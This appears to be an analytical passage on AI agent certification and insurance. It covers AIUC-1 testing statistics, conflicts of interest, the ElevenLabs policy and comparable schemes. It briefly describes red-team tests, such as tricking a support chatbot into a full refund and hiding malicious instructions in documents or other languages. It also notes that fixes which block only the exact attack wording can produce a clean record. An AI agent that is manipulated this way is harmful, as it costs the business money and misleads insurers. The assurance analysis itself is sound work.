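A company whose agent fails a test before certification can fix the agent and try again. *Why You Should Join*, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, illustrates this with an invented support chatbot that a tester tricks into paying a full refund. In the example, the company tightens the refund tool, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until the chatbot passes. The newsletter is openly promotional, but it gives the most detailed public account of the process.

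Mindgard reports that AIUC has not published a procedure or a grace period for certified agents that fail a quarterly test, and advises companies to ask their auditor. An insurer would want to know whether the certificate remains valid during repairs and whether anyone would tell the insurer about the failure.

The requirements don't state a pass mark either. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of requirement D002, a company has to supply a report by outside assessors with the risks they tested, their method, their findings, and a timetable for repairs. A report that found hallucinations in 5% of answers could meet the requirement as written. AIUC may apply a limit when it reviews the results, but a buyer cannot tell from the requirements alone what that limit is.

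The requirements don't set a number of test runs. Certified companies sometimes announce how many tests they underwent, and some share more details privately. For example, certificates and reports for the coding tool Cursor are available on request, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The retailer's insurer should ask for the full report, including every failure found before repairs.

AIUC suggests that banks keep a record of test methods, conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results. If AIUC published the same items for each agent it certifies, it would close most of these gaps, and outsiders could judge how far to rely on its certificates.

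### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents, has announced that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. In the announcement, the company says the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment" but doesn't give the number of failures.

If none of the 5,835 tests failed and the tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.051%, or about 1 in 1,950. This bound applies to the mix of scenarios in the test. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and with no failures the upper bound for a single category, such as data leakage, would be higher, at 0.7%.

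The tests are unlikely to be independent. Mindgard says that the scenario count includes many variants of the same kind of attack, such as the same malicious instruction typed by the user, hidden in a document or written in another language. An agent that resists one variant will often resist the others. If the 5,835 tests were variants of 200 techniques, and all variants of a technique succeeded or failed together, the upper bound would be 1.5%.

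Repairs during certification cause a bigger problem. Suppose the first round produces 58 failures, a rate of 1%. The company blocks those 58 attacks, AIUC repeats them, and the final record is clean. The repairs may have fixed the underlying weaknesses, or they may have blocked only the exact wording of the attacks. In the second case, the failure rate on new attacks is still close to 1%, despite the clean record. AIUC could check by running 299 new, independent attacks of the same kinds. If the repaired agent withstood all of them, that would support a rate below 1%. The quarterly retests could serve this purpose if they use scenarios the company hasn't seen.

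These figures don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. AIUC models its scenarios on documented failures of real AI systems, which is a good way to find serious weaknesses, but documented failures are rarely typical. A chatbot could resist every attack in the library and still give 3% of honest customers a wrong answer because it uses last year's refund policy. Hallucination tests might catch that fault if they used the retailer's own policy and typical questions, so the insurer should ask where the questions came from.

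A rough calculation shows the effect on the premium. Suppose 1,200 of the retailer's 1.2 million questions a year are attempts at fraud, and each success costs 2,000 euros. At a failure rate of 0.051%, fraud costs about 1,200 euros a year. At 10%, it costs 240,000 euros. Wrong answers to honest customers, at a rate of 1%, cost 2.4 million euros in both cases. Fraudsters repeat whatever works, so the real cost of a weakness could be much higher. The attack tests protect the insurer against a potentially serious loss, but in this example most of the expected cost comes from wrong answers to honest customers, which those tests don't measure.

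### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an active insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

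Little else about the policy is public. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the "leading insurers" it mentions or give the limit, premium or exclusions. AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs' limit could be much lower. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the policy pays whenever an agent makes a costly mistake or only when ElevenLabs is legally liable for it, which could determine whether a customer given a wrong answer about a refund is compensated.

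The larger difficulty is that testing the platform does not test how each customer sets up its agents. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, over 500 for every test, and customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools. A test of the platform can show that the shared safeguards work, but a customer could still give an agent the wrong refund policy or too much authority.

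AIUC makes the same point to banks, arguing in the filing that a supplier's certificate cannot show that a particular use of the system has suitable settings and controls. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, which implies that customers have to do the rest. One customer certified its own agent for property enquiries in four weeks. If the retailer built its chatbot on such a platform, its insurer should want the chatbot itself tested, even if the platform is certified.

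### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest describes AIUC's standard as modelled partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

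The outside auditor is only a partial remedy. Schellman, which says it is an independent assessor and not a consultant, examines evidence about controls, but AIUC runs the tests. The most important evidence about outputs therefore comes from the party with the largest commercial interest in a pass. AIUC also helps close the gaps in step 2 and then tests the result, whereas the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 forbid certifiers to advise clients on their AI management systems.

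Clients also have influence because they choose and pay their auditors, as in most certification schemes. ElevenLabs even contributes technical expertise to the standard that its own agents have to meet. Outside expertise probably improves the standard, but it would be more reassuring if somebody without a product to certify had the final say on the tests.

AIUC's founders respond that insurance corrects the incentives. A rating agency loses nothing directly when a bond it rated highly defaults, but AIUC loses money when agents it certified cause claims, so it has a reason to find their faults first. This argument is strong in principle if the company that tests an agent also pays for its mistakes out of its own capital.

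AIUC doesn't appear to be in that position. Why You Should Join and Mindgard both describe it as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for an insurer. The insurer issues the policy, collects the premiums and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as a partner, but neither AIUC's filing nor ElevenLabs' announcement confirms this. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and may also earn a bonus if claims stay low.

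Suppose an agent of this kind sells policies with premiums of 10 million dollars a year. It earns a 15% commission, plus a bonus of 500,000 dollars if claims stay below 6 million. If claims rise from 5 million to 15 million, the insurer pays an extra 10 million, while the agent loses its bonus but keeps its commission of 1.5 million. These terms are invented, but under any similar contract the agent would bear only a small share of the extra losses and would earn more commission by certifying more clients.

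The insurer has the stronger incentive. It can demand the test results, commission its own tests, or end the partnership if claims are too high. Losing its insurers would probably threaten AIUC's whole business, so the founders' argument has some force over several years. The argument is weaker in the short run, because liability claims can take years to settle and AIUC began selling policies only recently.

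A company that paid every claim itself would still have reason to care only about losses that lead to claims. A customer who never notices a wrong answer about a refund costs the insurer nothing, so a consumer regulator can't rely on the insurer's incentives to get such losses measured.

In the filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 as much as to its competitors. If every certified agent is tested against the same library of attacks, an attack missing from it could work on many agents at once, and their insurer would receive all the claims at the same time.

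Other firms also combine testing with insurance. Armilla AI began by evaluating and auditing AI models and is now a managing general agent that sells AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London, according to *Armilla AI* (Lloyd's). When Munich Re sells aiSure directly, it examines the model and carries the risk itself, which gives it a better incentive to examine the model carefully than a commission would.

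*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Licensing would help ensure competence, but verifiers chosen and paid by their clients would still depend on them. A partner insurer could act sooner and at little cost by picking a few certified agents at random each quarter and paying another laboratory to test them with new scenarios. The Gujarat experiment used similar repeat measurements to check pollution auditors.

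### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an AI assessment catalogue in 2021 that starts from the system's intended use instead of a library of attacks. An assessor first rates how much harm the system could do in each of six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Where the potential harm is more than minor, the developer analyses the risks, sets criteria (numerical where possible) and documents what it did to meet them. The assessor then judges whether the evidence is convincing.

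A paper of January 2026 applied the catalogue to facial emotion recognition, a task that shows why the choice of criteria matters. Suppose a system agrees with human labellers on 90% of faces, above its target of 85%. It agrees with them on 95% of younger people's faces but only 75% of older people's, which make up a quarter of the test set. The system meets the reliability criterion but would fail a fairness criterion that allowed a gap of at most five percentage points between the groups. The labels may also be wrong, because a person who looks angry to a labeller may only be concentrating, and running the test more times would not correct them.

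The catalogue also requires the developer to explain, in each area, how it will keep control as the system or its surroundings change. It does not fix a retest interval, and the developer proposes many of the criteria, as under ISO/IEC 42001. But the criteria concern the system's behaviour, and an assessor can reject weak evidence for them. This approach would suit the refund chatbot well, since it would start with the harm to customers and lead to a limit on wrong answers. However, two developers may choose different criteria and tests, which would make it hard for an insurer to compare their results.

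### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and communications regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to work out what to test in a real application and how to test it.

Deciding what to test was a large part of the work, because general benchmarks did not show whether an application was good enough for its particular use. Suitable test data was seldom ready, so testers often had to create it. The pilot also found that testers should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Before grading the refund chatbot's answer, for example, they could check whether it had retrieved the current refund policy. That would show whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the language model, which need different fixes.

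Testers often used language models as graders, and the pilot recommended designing these graders carefully and checking them against human judgement. This advice matches the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The pilot suggests that an insurer should expect to pay for some test design whenever it covers a new kind of application. However, seventeen volunteers cannot show how often generative AI fails in general, and the pilot did not set out to certify anyone. A standard library like AIUC's spreads the cost of test design over many clients, but the pilot gives reason to doubt that the library alone would fit the retailer's chatbot.

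### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What assessors examine | How often | Who tests the system | What ends the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | Annual surveillance audits and a full audit every three years | The organisation; the auditor checks its records | Expiry after three years, or withdrawal if the organisation no longer conforms |
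| AIUC-1 | Chosen agents and the controls around them | Annual audit and tests at least every three months | AIUC | Expiry after 12 months; no published procedure for a failed quarterly test, according to Mindgard |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI system, against criteria for its intended use | No fixed interval | The developer or an assessor | The catalogue does not itself provide a certificate |
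| Singapore's pilot | One generative AI application per organisation | Once | A specialist testing firm | The pilot did not issue certificates |
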